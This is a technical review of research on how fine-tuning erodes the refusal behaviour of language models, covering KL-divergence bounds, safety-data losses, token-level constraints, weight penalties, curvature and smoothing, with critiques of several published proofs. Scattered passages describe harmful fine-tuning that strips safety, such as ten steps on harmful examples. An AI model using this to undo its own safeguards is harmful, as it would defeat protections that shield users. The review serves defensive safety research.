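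Repeated rounds also have no natural stopping point. *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator* (2026) states that each round of iterative DPO moves the policy closer to one proportional to exp(r). The proof assumes that this policy maximises expected reward, which it does not. With two responses of reward 0 and 1, a uniform starting policy and β = 1, the first round reaches the policy proportional to exp(r) and the second overshoots it.

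Errors build up faster when they repeat. Over K exact rounds, the true reward's effect on the log odds grows like K, as does the effect of an error made every round, while the effect of independent errors grows only like √K. *TPMM-DPO* warns of progressive amplification, which is plausible when the same biased judge labels every round. *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (2026) tested repeated DPO cycles on a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model and found that neither of two persona traits was amplified when every cycle restarted from the initial model and used it as the reference. Restarting stops errors from accumulating through the reference, but it also discards the old preferences that the composition rule would have kept.

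## Bounds on behaviour lost in later fine-tuning

If fine-tuning barely changes the probabilities of a chatbot's responses to harmful requests, it can change how often the chatbot refuses them only slightly. KL divergence gives a precise bound on this change, but the bound is strong only when the divergence on those requests is well below one nat per response. Ordinary fine-tuning often produces far larger divergences, so much of the research concerns which prompts, tokens or weights to constrain.

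### From divergence to behaviour

Sort the possible responses to harmful requests into bad ones and acceptable ones. Merging responses into groups never increases KL divergence. If the old model gives a bad response with probability p and the new one with probability q, then

q log(q/p) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/(1 − p)) ≤ KL(π_new ‖ π_old).

Pinsker's inequality gives a simpler but looser limit, q − p ≤ √(KL/2). For p = 0.1%, the two limits on q are:

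| KL on harmful requests (nats per response) | Limit from Pinsker | Two-outcome limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 10% | 1.25% |
| 0.2 | 32% | 6.3% |
| 1.5 | 87% | 31% |
| 4 | none | 67% |
| 6.9 | none | 100% |

Pinsker's inequality does not account for the initial rate of bad responses. Raising that rate from 50% to 60% requires a KL divergence of 0.02, while raising it from 0.1% to 10.1% requires 0.37. KL alone cannot give a tighter bound than the two-outcome limit, because a model that multiplies the probability of every bad response by the same factor reaches that limit. If the 0.02 were forward KL, the limit for a starting rate of 0.1% would be 2.4%.

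The KL divergence for a whole response is the sum of the next-token divergences, averaged over the prefixes that the new model generates. In *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026), most ordinary fine-tuning runs stayed within 0.3 nats per token of the starting model. At that rate, the total reaches 6.9 nats after 23 tokens, and the guarantee no longer holds. Safety and helpfulness rewards both fell as the divergence grew. The paper therefore treats later fine-tuning as an unknown policy within a fixed KL distance, and tries to train the first model to withstand any such change.

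If the first five tokens settle whether the model refuses, only the divergence over those tokens matters. A divergence of 0.3 nats per token adds up to 1.5 nats, which limits bad responses to 31%. At 0.004 nats per token, the limit is 1.25%.

The bound applies only to prompts on which the divergence is controlled. *TMS* (2026) states it for any score between 0 and 1, with the divergence measured on the evaluation prompts. (Its limit of √(2 KL) is twice the one given by Pinsker's inequality.) If harmful requests make up a tenth of the prompts used in a KL penalty, an average divergence of 0.02 nats over all prompts allows at most 0.2 nats on the harmful ones, and so at most 6.3% bad responses. If they make up one prompt in 10,000, the same average allows up to 200 nats on them, which is too large to limit the rate of bad responses.

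### Adding a loss on safety examples

A developer can include harmful requests in the objective by training on safe answers to them. Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models*, analyse this method and a second one that restricts the weights. The first method minimises

(loss on the task examples) + λ (loss on the safety examples).

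The original alignment data are often unavailable, so the safety examples are usually a substitute for them. The safety gap is the model's loss on the original alignment data minus the lowest possible loss. This difference equals the forward KL from the ideal safe answers to the model's answers. If the ideal answers are bad 0.1% of the time, a gap of 0.02 therefore means that the model's answers are bad at most 2.4% of the time.

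Their first theorem bounds the safety gap of any exact solution. They leave out the constants, but a slightly tightened version of their proof gives

safety gap ≤ C/λ + 2C(a + b) + k.

Here a is the total variation distance between the original and substitute prompts, b is the average distance between their answers, and k is the average KL divergence from the original answers to the substitute ones. A larger λ reduces only the first term, and the other terms remain unless the substitute data resemble the original.

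The stated assumption is that log probabilities never exceed a constant C, which is true of every model with C = 0 because log probabilities are never positive. The proof requires their absolute values to be at most C, so that no response has a probability below e^(−C). For responses of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, C is then at least 1,080. Reducing the first term to 0.02 would require λ = 54,000, and a 1% difference between the two sets of prompts would add 22 nats.

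The second theorem concerns the capability gap, defined in the same way on the task data. It is at most

λ Σ D(x) KL(safe answers ‖ task answers),

where the sum runs over prompts that appear in both datasets and D(x) is the prompt's share of the safety data. Conflict therefore arises only where the same prompt calls for two different answers. The proof needs a single network that gives task answers to all task prompts and safe answers to all others. This is more than the stated assumption, under which the network need only represent each kind of answer.

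If the network can represent any policy, the solution has a simple form and both bounds improve. On a shared prompt, the best policy is a weighted average of the safe and task answers. The capability gap is then at most λ times the share of safety prompts that also appear in the task data, however much the answers differ. For example, if 5% of safety prompts are shared, λ = 1 and the answers are 10 nats apart, the bound is 0.05 instead of the theorem's 0.5. The gap on the substitute safety data is at most 1/λ, so λ = 50 keeps it to 0.02 or less.

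If the datasets share no prompts, both of these gaps are zero for any positive λ, and there is no trade-off. Datasets from different sources rarely contain identical prompts, so according to the theorems the trade-off should almost never occur. It occurs in practice because a network cannot adjust its answers to similar prompts independently, which the theorems do not account for.

### Keeping the weights in a ball

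The second method needs no safety data. It minimises the task loss while keeping the weights θ within a distance ρ of the aligned weights θ_s. Suppose the safety loss changes by at most L per unit of distance inside this ball. Then

safety gap after fine-tuning ≤ safety gap before + Lρ.

This third theorem holds for every point in the ball, including the one where training stops. But it takes L as given, and L is hard to determine because it depends on the curvature of the safety loss. Nobody knows the value of L for a large model.

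The fourth theorem says how much the task can still improve. Let g be the length of the task loss's gradient at θ_s, and let M limit how fast that gradient changes. The published bound is

capability gap after ≤ capability gap before − g²/(2M).

This formula cannot hold for every ρ, because it gives an improvement even at ρ = 0, where the weights cannot move. The proof takes a gradient step of length g/M, so it works only if that step fits inside the ball of radius ρ. For a smaller ball, the same argument guarantees a reduction of gρ − Mρ²/2. For example, with g = 2 and M = 10, the full step has length 0.2 and lowers the loss by at least 0.2, while a ball of radius 0.01 guarantees a reduction of only 0.0195.

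### The Llama-2 experiments

To test both methods, Chen and colleagues first trained the Llama-2-7B base model on Orca, a set of instructions with answers by GPT-4, and treated Orca as the original alignment data. They then fine-tuned the resulting model on other datasets with low-rank adapters.

The choice of substitute data affected how well the Orca behaviour was preserved, as the first theorem predicts. Two versions of the Alpaca dataset have the same prompts, but one has answers by GPT-4 and the other by an older model. The GPT-4 version preserved the behaviour better at every positive λ, and Orca itself worked best. Fine-tuning on code changes, whose prompts are very different from Orca's, left a smaller capability gap than fine-tuning on Alpaca. The weight constraint, implemented as a penalty on squared distance, kept the alignment gap small but limited learning more than the safety-data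 method did.

These results support the general picture, although the experiments used similar prompts rather than the identical ones in the theorem. They provide little evidence about safety, because the "safety gap" is the loss on 20,000 training examples from Orca, which consists of ordinary tasks such as summarisation and reasoning, and the experiments did not count refusals.

### Restraining the first tokens

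In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2025) argue that refusal depends mostly on how a response begins. The Llama-2-7B base model gave harmful answers to 69% of a set of harmful instructions, but to only 16% when its answer had to start with "I cannot". The chat version differed from the base model mainly in its probabilities for the first few tokens.

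Harmless training data can disturb the first tokens of a response. A chatbot tends to open with a phrase such as "Sure, I'd be happy to help", while task examples often start directly with the answer. This mismatch produces large gradients at the first positions. The rate of harmful responses rose from 1.5% to 22% after ten steps of training on dialogue summaries, close to the 25.5% measured after more than 600 steps.

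Their remedy is a loss with a separate strength β_t for each token position t:

−Σ_t (2/β_t) log σ(β_t ℓ_t), where ℓ_t = log( π(y_t | x, y_<t) / π_old(y_t | x, y_<t) ).

Here y_t is the example's token at position t, y_<t is the tokens before it, and π_old is the aligned model. The gradient is the usual supervised gradient multiplied by 2σ(−β_t ℓ_t). This factor starts at 1 and shrinks as the token becomes more likely than it was under π_old. Once training has made a token ten times as likely, the factor is 0.89 for β_t = 0.1 but 0.02 for β_t = 2. Qi and colleagues set β_t to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest.

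They prove that the loss approaches that of ordinary supervised training as β_t goes to zero. As β_t grows, it approaches 2 max(−ℓ_t, 0), which is smallest only when the new model equals the old one, provided every token in the vocabulary can occur at that position in the data. But real datasets usually have one answer per prompt, and the limiting loss is then zero for any model that makes the example's token at least as likely as before. It therefore removes the incentive to change without penalising change. They also derive the loss from an objective with a KL penalty at every token, but the derivation drops a KL term. None of these results bounds how many refusals survive.

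The experiments on ordinary data are also less favourable to the loss than they first appear. The full method includes a warm-up, in which the learning rate rises gradually over the first ten steps. For Llama-2-7B-Chat, the table gives the percentage of harmful responses after training on dialogue summaries, database queries and school mathematics, with the mathematics accuracy in the last column:

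| Training | Summaries | Queries | Mathematics | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 25.5 |
| Supervised | 23.4 | 15.4 | 3.3 | 41.7 |
| Supervised with warm-up | 3.8 | 3.3 | 2.9 | 41.6 |
| New loss without warm-up | 23.1 | 2.0 | 3.1 | 37.2 |
| New loss with warm-up | 3.2 | 3.2 | 2.0 | 37.4 |

Warm-up alone achieves nearly all of the improvement without reducing accuracy. Qi and colleagues attribute the improvement mainly to the loss, but their evidence comes from training on harmful data. Restraining every token with β_t = 2 also preserved refusals, but mathematics accuracy fell to 2.1%. Even plain supervised training left harmful responses below 3% in a second model, Gemma-1.1-7B-IT, so there was little harm to prevent.

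Two 2026 methods choose tokens by their identity instead of their position. *Few Tokens, Big Leverage* finds safety-related tokens by comparing the probabilities of an aligned model and its base model. *Guardrails in Logit Space* (Bach and Tran, 2026) picks words common in refusals, such as "I" and "cannot", and penalises the squared change in their logits at every position of the training data.

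After training on Alpaca with rank-32 adapters, Llama-2-7B-Chat gave harmful responses 31.7% of the time with no penalty, 0.6% with a penalty on "cannot" and 0% with a penalty on "I". In a separate comparison, the penalty raised the loss on the new data only slightly, from 0.79 to 0.80.

Bach and Tran prove no guarantee, and keeping a token's logit fixed does not keep its probability fixed. If "I" has a probability of 90% and the logit of its only rival rises by 2.2, the probability of "I" falls to 50% without any penalty. They also found that penalising randomly chosen tokens made the model safer, which suggests that much of the benefit comes from restraining drift in general and less from the link between these words and refusal.

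### Does drift on the new task predict forgetting?

All the bounds so far require control of the divergence on prompts where the old behaviour matters. In language models, divergence on the new task's prompts is a weaker substitute than the R² of 0.96 mentioned earlier suggests. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) reports that figure for a small image classifier and 0.71 for language models.

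The classifier first learned two tasks, recognising clothes and telling odd digits from even ones. For the second, any digit of the right parity counted as correct, so many different policies were perfect. Further training on digits alone then damaged the recognition of clothes. Across hundreds of runs, these quantities predicted the damage:

| Change measured | R² |
|---|---|
| Forward KL on the new task | 0.96 |
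| Reverse KL on the new task | 0.93 |
| Total variation on the new task | 0.80 |
| Weights (three measures) | 0.34 to 0.58 |
| Internal activations (two measures) | 0.52 to 0.55 |

The weak result for weights is bad news for methods that restrict weight distance, though a small classifier may be a poor guide.

The language-model experiments trained the 3-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 chat model on mathematics, science questions or tool use. Reinforcement learning without a KL penalty left scores on older benchmarks nearly unchanged, while supervised training that reached the same accuracy on the new task lowered them substantially. These benchmarks covered knowledge, reasoning, instruction following and coding, but not refusal of harmful requests.

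Other researchers find a weaker relationship between KL divergence and forgetting. In *Retaining by Doing* (2025), reinforcement learning again forgot less, but the correlation between KL and forgetting was only 0.52, and a larger divergence did not always mean more forgetting. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) found a moderate positive correlation on one dataset and often a negative one on another, each based on only six runs. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) also reports that output KL does not fully predict forgetting. It found that reinforcement learning preserved more of the model's internal circuits but learned the new task more slowly. Low divergence on the new task therefore suggests less forgetting, but developers still have to test the old behaviour directly.

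### Why reinforcement learning moves less

Unlike supervised training, reinforcement learning trains on the model's own responses and makes the wrong ones less likely. Shenfeld and colleagues tested these two differences separately. Training on the model's own correct answers, without penalising wrong ones, retained old skills about as well as full reinforcement learning. Training on outside answers while penalising wrong ones behaved like ordinary supervised training. Supervised training can even retain more than reinforcement learning. When they trained a classifier on the correct labels closest to its existing behaviour, it forgot less than with any other method they tested.

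Their theory starts from the fact that, among all policies that are always correct, the one closest to the old model in reverse KL is the old model restricted to its correct responses. Suppose the old model gives probability 0.15 to correct answer A, 0.05 to correct answer B, and 0.8 to a wrong answer. The restricted policy gives A 0.75 and B 0.25, and its divergence from the old model is log 5, or 1.6 nats. Supervised training on examples that always use B ends at a divergence of 3.0 nats. The divergence can be far larger if the examples come from another model whose wording the old model would almost never produce.

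They then state that policy-gradient training converges to the closest perfect policy. This is not true of plain gradient ascent, even with a separate logit for each response. More likely responses receive larger updates, so A's probability grows relative to B's throughout training. In the example, A already has more than 95% of the probability when the success rate reaches 99%, and in the limit it has all of it, which gives a divergence of 1.9 nats.

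The proof avoids this by assuming that every step reaches the restricted policy almost exactly, with errors that have a finite sum. But under gradient ascent the errors shrink only like 1/t, so their sum is infinite. Two other assumptions contradict each other, since a policy that gives every response some probability cannot always be correct. Still, 1.9 nats is well below 3.0, so the theory is right that learning from one's own samples favours nearby solutions. Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't explain why staying close on the new task protects old skills.

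*A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) analyses forgetting directly in a simple model, where the policy is a mixture of an old and a new behaviour. At the optimum of supervised training, the old behaviour's weight equals its share of the training data, so it is zero when training uses only new data. The paper's version of reinforcement learning retains the old behaviour, but its target distribution already includes that behaviour. Supervised training towards the same target would retain it too, so the result reflects the choice of target as much as the method.

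*Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) shows that supervised training can cause forgetting even when every label is correct. In its one-token model of classification, fitting a task's preferred style of answer can shift the boundary between the classes and disrupt earlier predictions. Exact policy gradients avoid this if the policy starts symmetric within each class. If the starting probabilities are unequal, the more likely answer pulls ahead, as A does above.

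### Safety under verifiable rewards

Reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers is the case where retention looks most promising. Cho, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, study it with the closed-form optimum. They group responses into "token paths" and assume that training changes only how often the model takes each path. Let g be a path's chance of success, s its chance of being safe, and w = exp(g/β). On a given prompt, the safety rate then changes by

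Cov(s, w)/E[w],

with both averages taken under the old model. They state this as an upper bound, but it holds with equality. If success and safety are independent, the change is zero for every β.

In the dependent case, the change is at most the square root of the chi-squared divergence, without the earlier factor of one half. This bound is often vacuous. If the old model succeeds 20% of the time and β is small, the bound is about 2, but the change can never exceed 1. When rewards are pass-or-fail, a direct argument gives a much tighter bound. The optimum makes no response more than 1/0.2 = 5 times as likely as under the old model, so unsafe responses can rise from 0.1% to at most 0.5%.

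These results cover only prompts in the training objective, and mathematics training usually includes no harmful requests. Cho and colleagues also used a very weak penalty, with β = 0.0001 for their 7-billion-parameter models and 0.001 for the 32-billion-parameter one.

Across five sets of harmful prompts, their reinforcement-learning runs lowered the rate of harmful responses by 3 percentage points on average, while two supervised models had rates 25 points above their starting model. The first average includes models that were not safety-trained chatbots to begin with. One of them, a mathematics model, gave harmful responses to 63% of the prompts in BeaverTails, the largest set, and had much room to improve. The models that started as chatbots had these rates on the same prompts:

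| Starting model | Before | After reinforcement learning | After supervised training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 14.3% | 17.1% (mathematics), 14.9% (code) | not tested |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 9.9% | 15.7% (mathematics) | 27.5% and 50.3% |

The larger chatbot's rise of nearly six points is about four times its standard error, but its rates on the four smaller sets barely changed. Reinforcement learning did much less damage here than supervised training, but other groups had trained the two supervised models on different data, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the training method.

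## Penalties on weight distance and the curvature problem

A strong enough penalty on the squared distance between the new and old weights makes gradient descent converge to a single solution. The penalty does not guarantee that the model behaves as it did before fine-tuning, because some small changes to the weights affect behaviour far more than others. Several recent theorems therefore concern the direction in which fine-tuning moves the weights, and they are less reassuring than the convergence result.

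### What a squared penalty proves

Let ℓ be the fine-tuning loss and θ₀ the old weights, and add the penalty (ρ/2)‖θ − θ₀‖². Suppose the gradient of ℓ changes by at most L per unit of distance, so that the curvature of ℓ lies between −L and L in every direction. The penalty adds ρ to each of these curvatures. If ρ exceeds L, the penalised loss curves upwards everywhere and has a single minimum. Gradient descent with step size 1/(ρ + L) then multiplies the excess loss by at most

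2L/(ρ + L)

per step, which is one half at ρ = 3L.

The argument does not require linear features or realisability. But a deep network generally has no finite L over all possible weights, so the bound has to hold in a region that training never leaves.

The penalty also restricts learning. If the gradient at θ₀ has length g, the new minimum lies within g/(ρ − L) of θ₀. With g = 2 and L = 10, a penalty of ρ = 30 limits movement to 0.1 and the reduction in ℓ to 0.25. This is little more than the 0.2 that a single gradient step guaranteed in the earlier example, where the weights were kept in a ball. At ρ = 300, the whole run can reduce the loss by at most 0.014. A value of ρ just above L allows more movement but makes convergence very slow.

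### Moving the anchor

*Lisa* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) relaxes this restriction by updating the weights that the penalty ties the model to. The method is for companies that let customers fine-tune a model on their own data, which may include harmful examples. It alternates between training on safety data and the customer's data. Each phase penalises squared distance from the weights at the end of the previous phase, so the model can move a long way over many rounds.

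The convergence theorem requires that ρ > L, that each phase is solved exactly, and that the sequence of weights has a limit point. It also assumes the Kurdyka-Łojasiewicz property, which generalises the Polyak-Łojasiewicz condition. Under these assumptions, the safety gradient at the end of one phase and the customer gradient at the end of the next sum to zero in the limit. Convergence is geometric in favourable cases and slower in others.

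The theorem evaluates the two gradients at different weights, so the final model may not minimise the combined loss. Suppose the model has one weight w, the safety loss is w²/2 and the customer's loss is (w − 1)²/2. The combined loss is lowest at w = 0.5. With ρ = 2, the method ends up alternating between 0.4 after the safety phase and 0.6 after the customer phase. With ρ = 10, the final value is 0.52, but each round removes only 17% of the remaining error, compared with 56% at ρ = 2. In this example the method converges for every positive ρ, so ρ > L is sufficient but not necessary for convergence.

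Huang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B to classify the sentiment of film reviews. The table averages over datasets in which 0% to 30% of the examples were harmful:

| Training | Harmful responses | Task accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 48.3% | 95.3% |
| Penalty towards the original aligned model | 42.9% | 18.2% |
| Alternating phases, no penalty | 46.1% | 95.2% |
| Moving penalty, no safety data | 32.5% | 87.0% |
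| Full method | 39.6% | 94.8% |

The fixed penalty nearly prevented learning, though a weaker one might have done better. The full method could also reduce accuracy on harder tasks. Llama-2's accuracy on school mathematics fell from 22.1% with ordinary fine-tuning to 17.9%, although Mistral-7B's rose from 24.3% to 28.0%.

The method has not been shown to help when the fine-tuning data is harmless. When the film-review data contained no harmful examples, the rate of harmful responses was 34.6% after ordinary fine-tuning and 34.9% with the full method. The aligned model's rate was already about 34% before fine-tuning, so it was poorly aligned from the start.

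The experiments also depart from the theorem by using 100 safety steps and 900 customer steps per round instead of exact solutions, and nobody knows whether their ρ of 1 exceeded L. Still, the combined gradient fell towards zero under a strong penalty, while without a penalty it dropped at first and then rose again.

### Why distance is a poor measure of change

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, compared random changes to the weights with the most harmful ones. They added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to every weight of Qwen2.5-7B. With 99% confidence, more than 90% of random directions left the model's safety score intact, although the noise moved the weights a total distance of about 840. They then searched for the most damaging direction in each of three models, and even the smallest step they tried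 along it destroyed the model's abilities.

The Fisher information matrix describes this difference for small changes. It is the average of ∇log π(y | x) ∇log π(y | x)ᵀ over safety prompts and the old model's responses to them. If F is this matrix and Δ the change in the weights, the forward KL divergence on those prompts is approximately

½ ΔᵀFΔ.

Suppose a model has a billion weights, and F has 100 eigenvalues equal to 1,000, with the rest equal to zero. Changing the weights by a distance of 0.1 produces an average divergence of 0.0000005 nats if the direction is random, but 5 nats if the change lies within the 100 sensitive directions. A squared-distance penalty is the same for both changes.

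### The instability condition

A random update would almost certainly miss the sensitive directions, yet harmless fine-tuning data often damage safety. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* attributes this to the curvature of the fine-tuning loss. Let g be the gradient of that loss at the old weights and H its matrix of second derivatives. The paper's alignment instability condition has three parts:

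- **Low-rank sensitivity.** F has d eigenvalues of at least λ, and the others add up to almost nothing. The d corresponding directions form the sensitive subspace.
- **Initial orthogonality.** Almost none of g lies in the sensitive subspace.
- **Curvature coupling.** The part of Hg that lies in the sensitive subspace has length at least γ, after weighting by the square root of F.

The analysis replaces gradient descent with gradient flow, in which the steps are infinitely small and time t corresponds to the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps. The weights then follow

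θ(t) − θ₀ = −t g + (t²/2) Hg + terms of order t³.

Training starts in the direction −g, which is almost harmless, but the curvature bends the path by Hg. The weighted distance moved within the sensitive subspace is therefore about γt²/2. Putting this into the formula ½ΔᵀFΔ gives a safety loss of about

γ²t⁴/8.

Doubling the training time multiplies this by 16. With γ = 1, the predicted loss is 0.0002 nats at t = 0.2, 0.0032 at t = 0.4 and 0.051 at t = 0.8. Such growth would look like a long period of stability followed by a sudden failure. (The published law has an extra factor of λ, but γ already includes the weighting by F.)

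Even a slight overlap between g and the sensitive subspace matters more than curvature at the start. For example, a weighted overlap of 0.1 moves the weights further than a curvature of γ = 1 until t = 0.2, and until then the loss grows more like t² than t⁴.

### A gap in the fourth-power law

The quadratic drift follows from the condition, but the fourth-power loss does not. The formula ½ΔᵀFΔ has an error of order ‖Δ‖³. Since the weights move a distance of order t, this error is of order t³, which is larger than t⁴ early in training. The published proof subtracts the t³ error from a t⁴ term and keeps the t⁴ result.

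A model with two weights, a and b, shows that this matters. Both weights start at zero, and the model refuses harmful requests with probability

σ(4 + b − a²/2).

Let the fine-tuning loss be −a − ab + a³/6. All three parts of the condition hold, since initially only b affects refusals, the gradient points entirely along a, and the term −ab bends the path towards b. Gradient flow gives a = t and b = t²/2, so the drift is quadratic, consistent with the theorem. But b − a²/2 stays at zero, and the model refuses 98.2% of harmful requests throughout.

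The set of weights that produce the original behaviour is curved, and in this example training follows the curve. An appendix to the paper allows the sensitive subspace to rotate, under an extra condition that excludes this example, but its proof contains the same t³ error. Applying the coupling condition to log probabilities repairs the law. If these start with zero velocity and have a nonzero acceleration that differs between responses, the KL divergence grows like t⁴.

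Even the repaired law would apply only to an early period of unspecified length. The main theorems also assume that the original model exactly matches the ideal safe behaviour, although another appendix weakens this assumption. A real chatbot falls short of that ideal, so further training can also make it safer. Finally, we cannot infer from a conditional lower bound how often its condition holds.

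### What the experiments measured

*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* reports evidence for low-rank sensitivity but does not measure γ or growth over time. The researchers compressed the gradients of each weight matrix to 4,096 numbers, estimated F from 100 safe responses, and found that a few eigenvalues dominated. However, with one gradient per response, at most 100 of the 4,096 eigenvalues can be nonzero, so the sample size alone guarantees some of this concentration.

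γ requires only the product Hg, which automatic differentiation can compute without forming H, using a few times the computation needed for a gradient. An approximate test therefore seems feasible, although the curvature calculation is too computationally demanding according to the paper.

The researchers also fine-tuned two small chatbots on several datasets. A judge model scored their answers to 520 harmful requests from 1 (harmless) to 5:

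| Fine-tuning data | Qwen3-1.7B, LoRA | Qwen3-1.7B, full | Llama-3.2-3B, LoRA | Llama-3.2-3B, full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.24 | 1.24 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| Dialogue summaries | 2.07 | 2.15 | 1.10 | 1.77 |
| 100 mathematics problems | 3.63 | 3.42 | 1.10 | 1.38 |
| Bad medical advice | 3.92 | 3.86 | 2.46 | 3.65 |
| Harmful answers | 4.55 | 3.98 | 4.89 | 4.51 |

The paper concludes that all fine-tuning made the models more harmful, but Llama with LoRA was unaffected by the summaries and the mathematics problems. Low rank tightens generalisation bounds, but it does not keep an update out of the sensitive subspace. For Qwen, the mathematics problems did slightly more damage with LoRA than with full fine-tuning.

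The overlap score ΔᵀFΔ, calculated from the actual weight changes, was generally higher after full fine-tuning on the dangerous datasets than on the harmless ones, with one exception. It did not clearly predict harm after LoRA. The score may be useful for choosing which fine-tuned models to test first, but it requires the finished weights, so developers cannot use it to predict harm before training. It also measures where the weights ended up, which an initial overlap could explain as well as curvature could.

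### Small movements that guarantee side effects

Fine-tuning can cause side effects without curvature when the training gradients overlap with sensitive directions from the start. In *Local Edits, Global Spillover*, Awasthi, Gupta and colleagues prove a lower bound on these side effects for models trained with squared error on a few examples.

For a model whose outputs are linear in its weights, the proof is short. Suppose training has to change the outputs on its examples by a vector of length r, and one unit of movement changes them by at most s. The weights must then move at least r/s. Gradient descent moves only along combinations of the training examples' gradients. If a unit of movement along any such combination changes the outputs on other prompts by at least γ_ov, in root mean square, the side effect is at least

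γ_ov r/s.

For nonlinear models, the proof uses the fact that fine-tuning can fit a few examples without moving the weights far. This keeps the linear approximation accurate, so the lower bound on side effects still holds, with a smaller constant. The proof therefore depends on the weights staying close to their starting values.

If r = 1, s = 10 and γ_ov = 3, the weights move by 0.1 and outputs elsewhere change by 0.3. If every gradient were ten times as large, the weights would move by 0.01, but outputs elsewhere would still change by 0.3.

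A distance penalty does not improve this ratio when there is one training example. A penalty of strength ρ reduces the intended change to a fraction s²/(s² + ρ) of its target and scales the side effect by the same factor. At ρ = 100, the penalty halves both.

The theorem does not distinguish harmful side effects from harmless ones. It also weakens as the number of examples grows, because γ_ov depends on the direction with the least effect elsewhere. The experiments used linear regression and small networks, including one with a single attention layer. Side effects rose with the overlap. A squared-distance penalty substantially reduced how far the weights moved, but side effects were still large when the overlap was high. Awasthi and colleagues acknowledge that language models need a more detailed study.

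### How alignment is lost and regained

Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, follow the probability S of an aligned response directly. The simplest case has one-token responses and gradients that act on each token's logit separately. Let q₊ be the model's distribution over aligned responses, q₋ its distribution over the others, and p the distribution in the new training data. A gradient step of size η changes S by about

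η S(1 − S) [ (q₊ − q₋)·p − S Σq₊² + (1 − S) Σq₋² ].

The first term in the brackets is the driving force, which depends on whether the new data resemble aligned responses. The other two terms form the rebound force, which opposes whichever kind of response currently dominates. Suppose S = 0.9 and the unaligned responses are spread evenly over ten tokens. If all refusals use one token, the rebound is −0.89. If refusals are also spread evenly over ten tokens, it is −0.08. Varied refusals should therefore be harder to undo, and Huang and colleagues report experiments consistent with this.

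The change in S depends on the new data and on S itself, as well as on the rebound. If the new data match the model's own responses, the two forces cancel exactly. The factor S(1 − S) also makes S fall more slowly when nearly all responses are aligned, since it is 0.09 at S = 0.9 but about 0.001 at S = 0.999.

The theory also predicts that a model will regain lost alignment faster than it first learned it, because the earlier training concentrated its aligned responses on those in the alignment data. Experiments on safety, sentiment and emergent misalignment (broad misbehaviour after narrow training) agreed with this prediction. A short round of safety training after fine-tuning may therefore restore alignment, but the theorem does not specify how short it can be. The theorem is accurate only to first order in η, and it assumes that the relative interactions between gradients stay stable,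 which excludes much of the rotation that *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* describes.

### Projection and curvature-aware penalties

Projection methods remove the part of each update that lies in the sensitive subspace. Unlike a distance penalty, they can improve the ratio of learning to side effects. If a training gradient has a cosine of 0.8 with the sensitive subspace, 60% of its length remains after projection, so the model can still learn the example by moving 1.7 times as far. If the gradient lies entirely within the subspace, the model cannot learn the example this way.

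A projection calculated once, before training, removes only the first-order effect. In the two-weight model above, it would hold b at zero while a rose towards 1.41, which would lower refusals from 98.2% to 95.3%. Ordinary training, without the projection, avoids this loss.

Recalculating the projection at every step keeps the weights moving at right angles to the current gradients of a set of log probabilities, so gradient flow never changes those probabilities. With steps of size η, the drift over a run of fixed length is of order η. This guarantee covers only the responses whose gradients the method uses, and an optimiser such as Adam can undo the projection by rescaling the update afterwards. Computing so many gradients at every step also takes a lot of compute.

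A curvature-aware penalty replaces ‖Δ‖² with ΔᵀFΔ, which penalises movement in sensitive directions more heavily. Elastic weight consolidation, a 2017 method from continual learning, uses a simplified F with one number per weight. Huang and colleagues include a method of that name in their comparison, but they describe its penalty as plain squared distance, so its poor result is not evidence for or against Fisher weighting.

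To second order, the full penalty equals twice the forward KL divergence on the safety prompts. Theory establishes only this approximation, which fails in the two-weight model for the same reason the fixed projection does. Computing the KL divergence directly on the safety prompts avoids the approximation but requires running the model on those prompts during training. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* recommends methods that track the sensitive subspace and limit acceleration into it, but does not provide one.

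### Bounds from smoothing

The earlier theorem about keeping weights within a ball depends on how fast safety can change per unit of distance, and smoothing provides a number for this rate. Chen and colleagues add random normal noise of standard deviation σ to every weight of a model, and bound the noisy model's worst-case loss of performance under any fine-tuning, including malicious fine-tuning.

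If fine-tuning moves the weights a distance D, the noisy versions of the old and new models are normal distributions whose centres are D apart. These distributions overlap, and any score between 0 and 1 can therefore differ between them by at most

D/(σ√(2π)), or about 0.4 D/σ.

This bound holds for every direction and every network and requires no assumption about curvature. But it is vacuous once the total movement D exceeds about 2.5σ. With σ = 0.01, D must be at most 0.0025 for the bound to keep the loss of safety below 10 percentage points. If typical weights are about 0.02 and the model stores them in bfloat16, a movement of that size can change roughly 400 of its seven billion weights by the smallest possible amount.

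More noise would extend the guarantee to larger weight distances, but the model must still work with that noise added to its weights. If fine-tuning moves each of seven billion weights by 0.0001, the Euclidean distance is 8.4, and the same guarantee requires noise with σ = 33, more than a thousand times the size of a typical weight.

The measured benefits are larger than the proved ones. Chen and colleagues found that training a model to withstand random noise reduced later forgetting. The relevance of this result depends on how closely fine-tuning resembles random noise. Along the path from Qwen2.5-7B to an official version fine-tuned on data similar to the original training data, safety held up about as well as it did under random changes. When they fine-tuned the model on Alpaca, whose data are less similar, safety declined after a shorter distance. Ten steps on harmful examples destroyed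 the model's safety but left its scores on general knowledge, mathematics and code intact.
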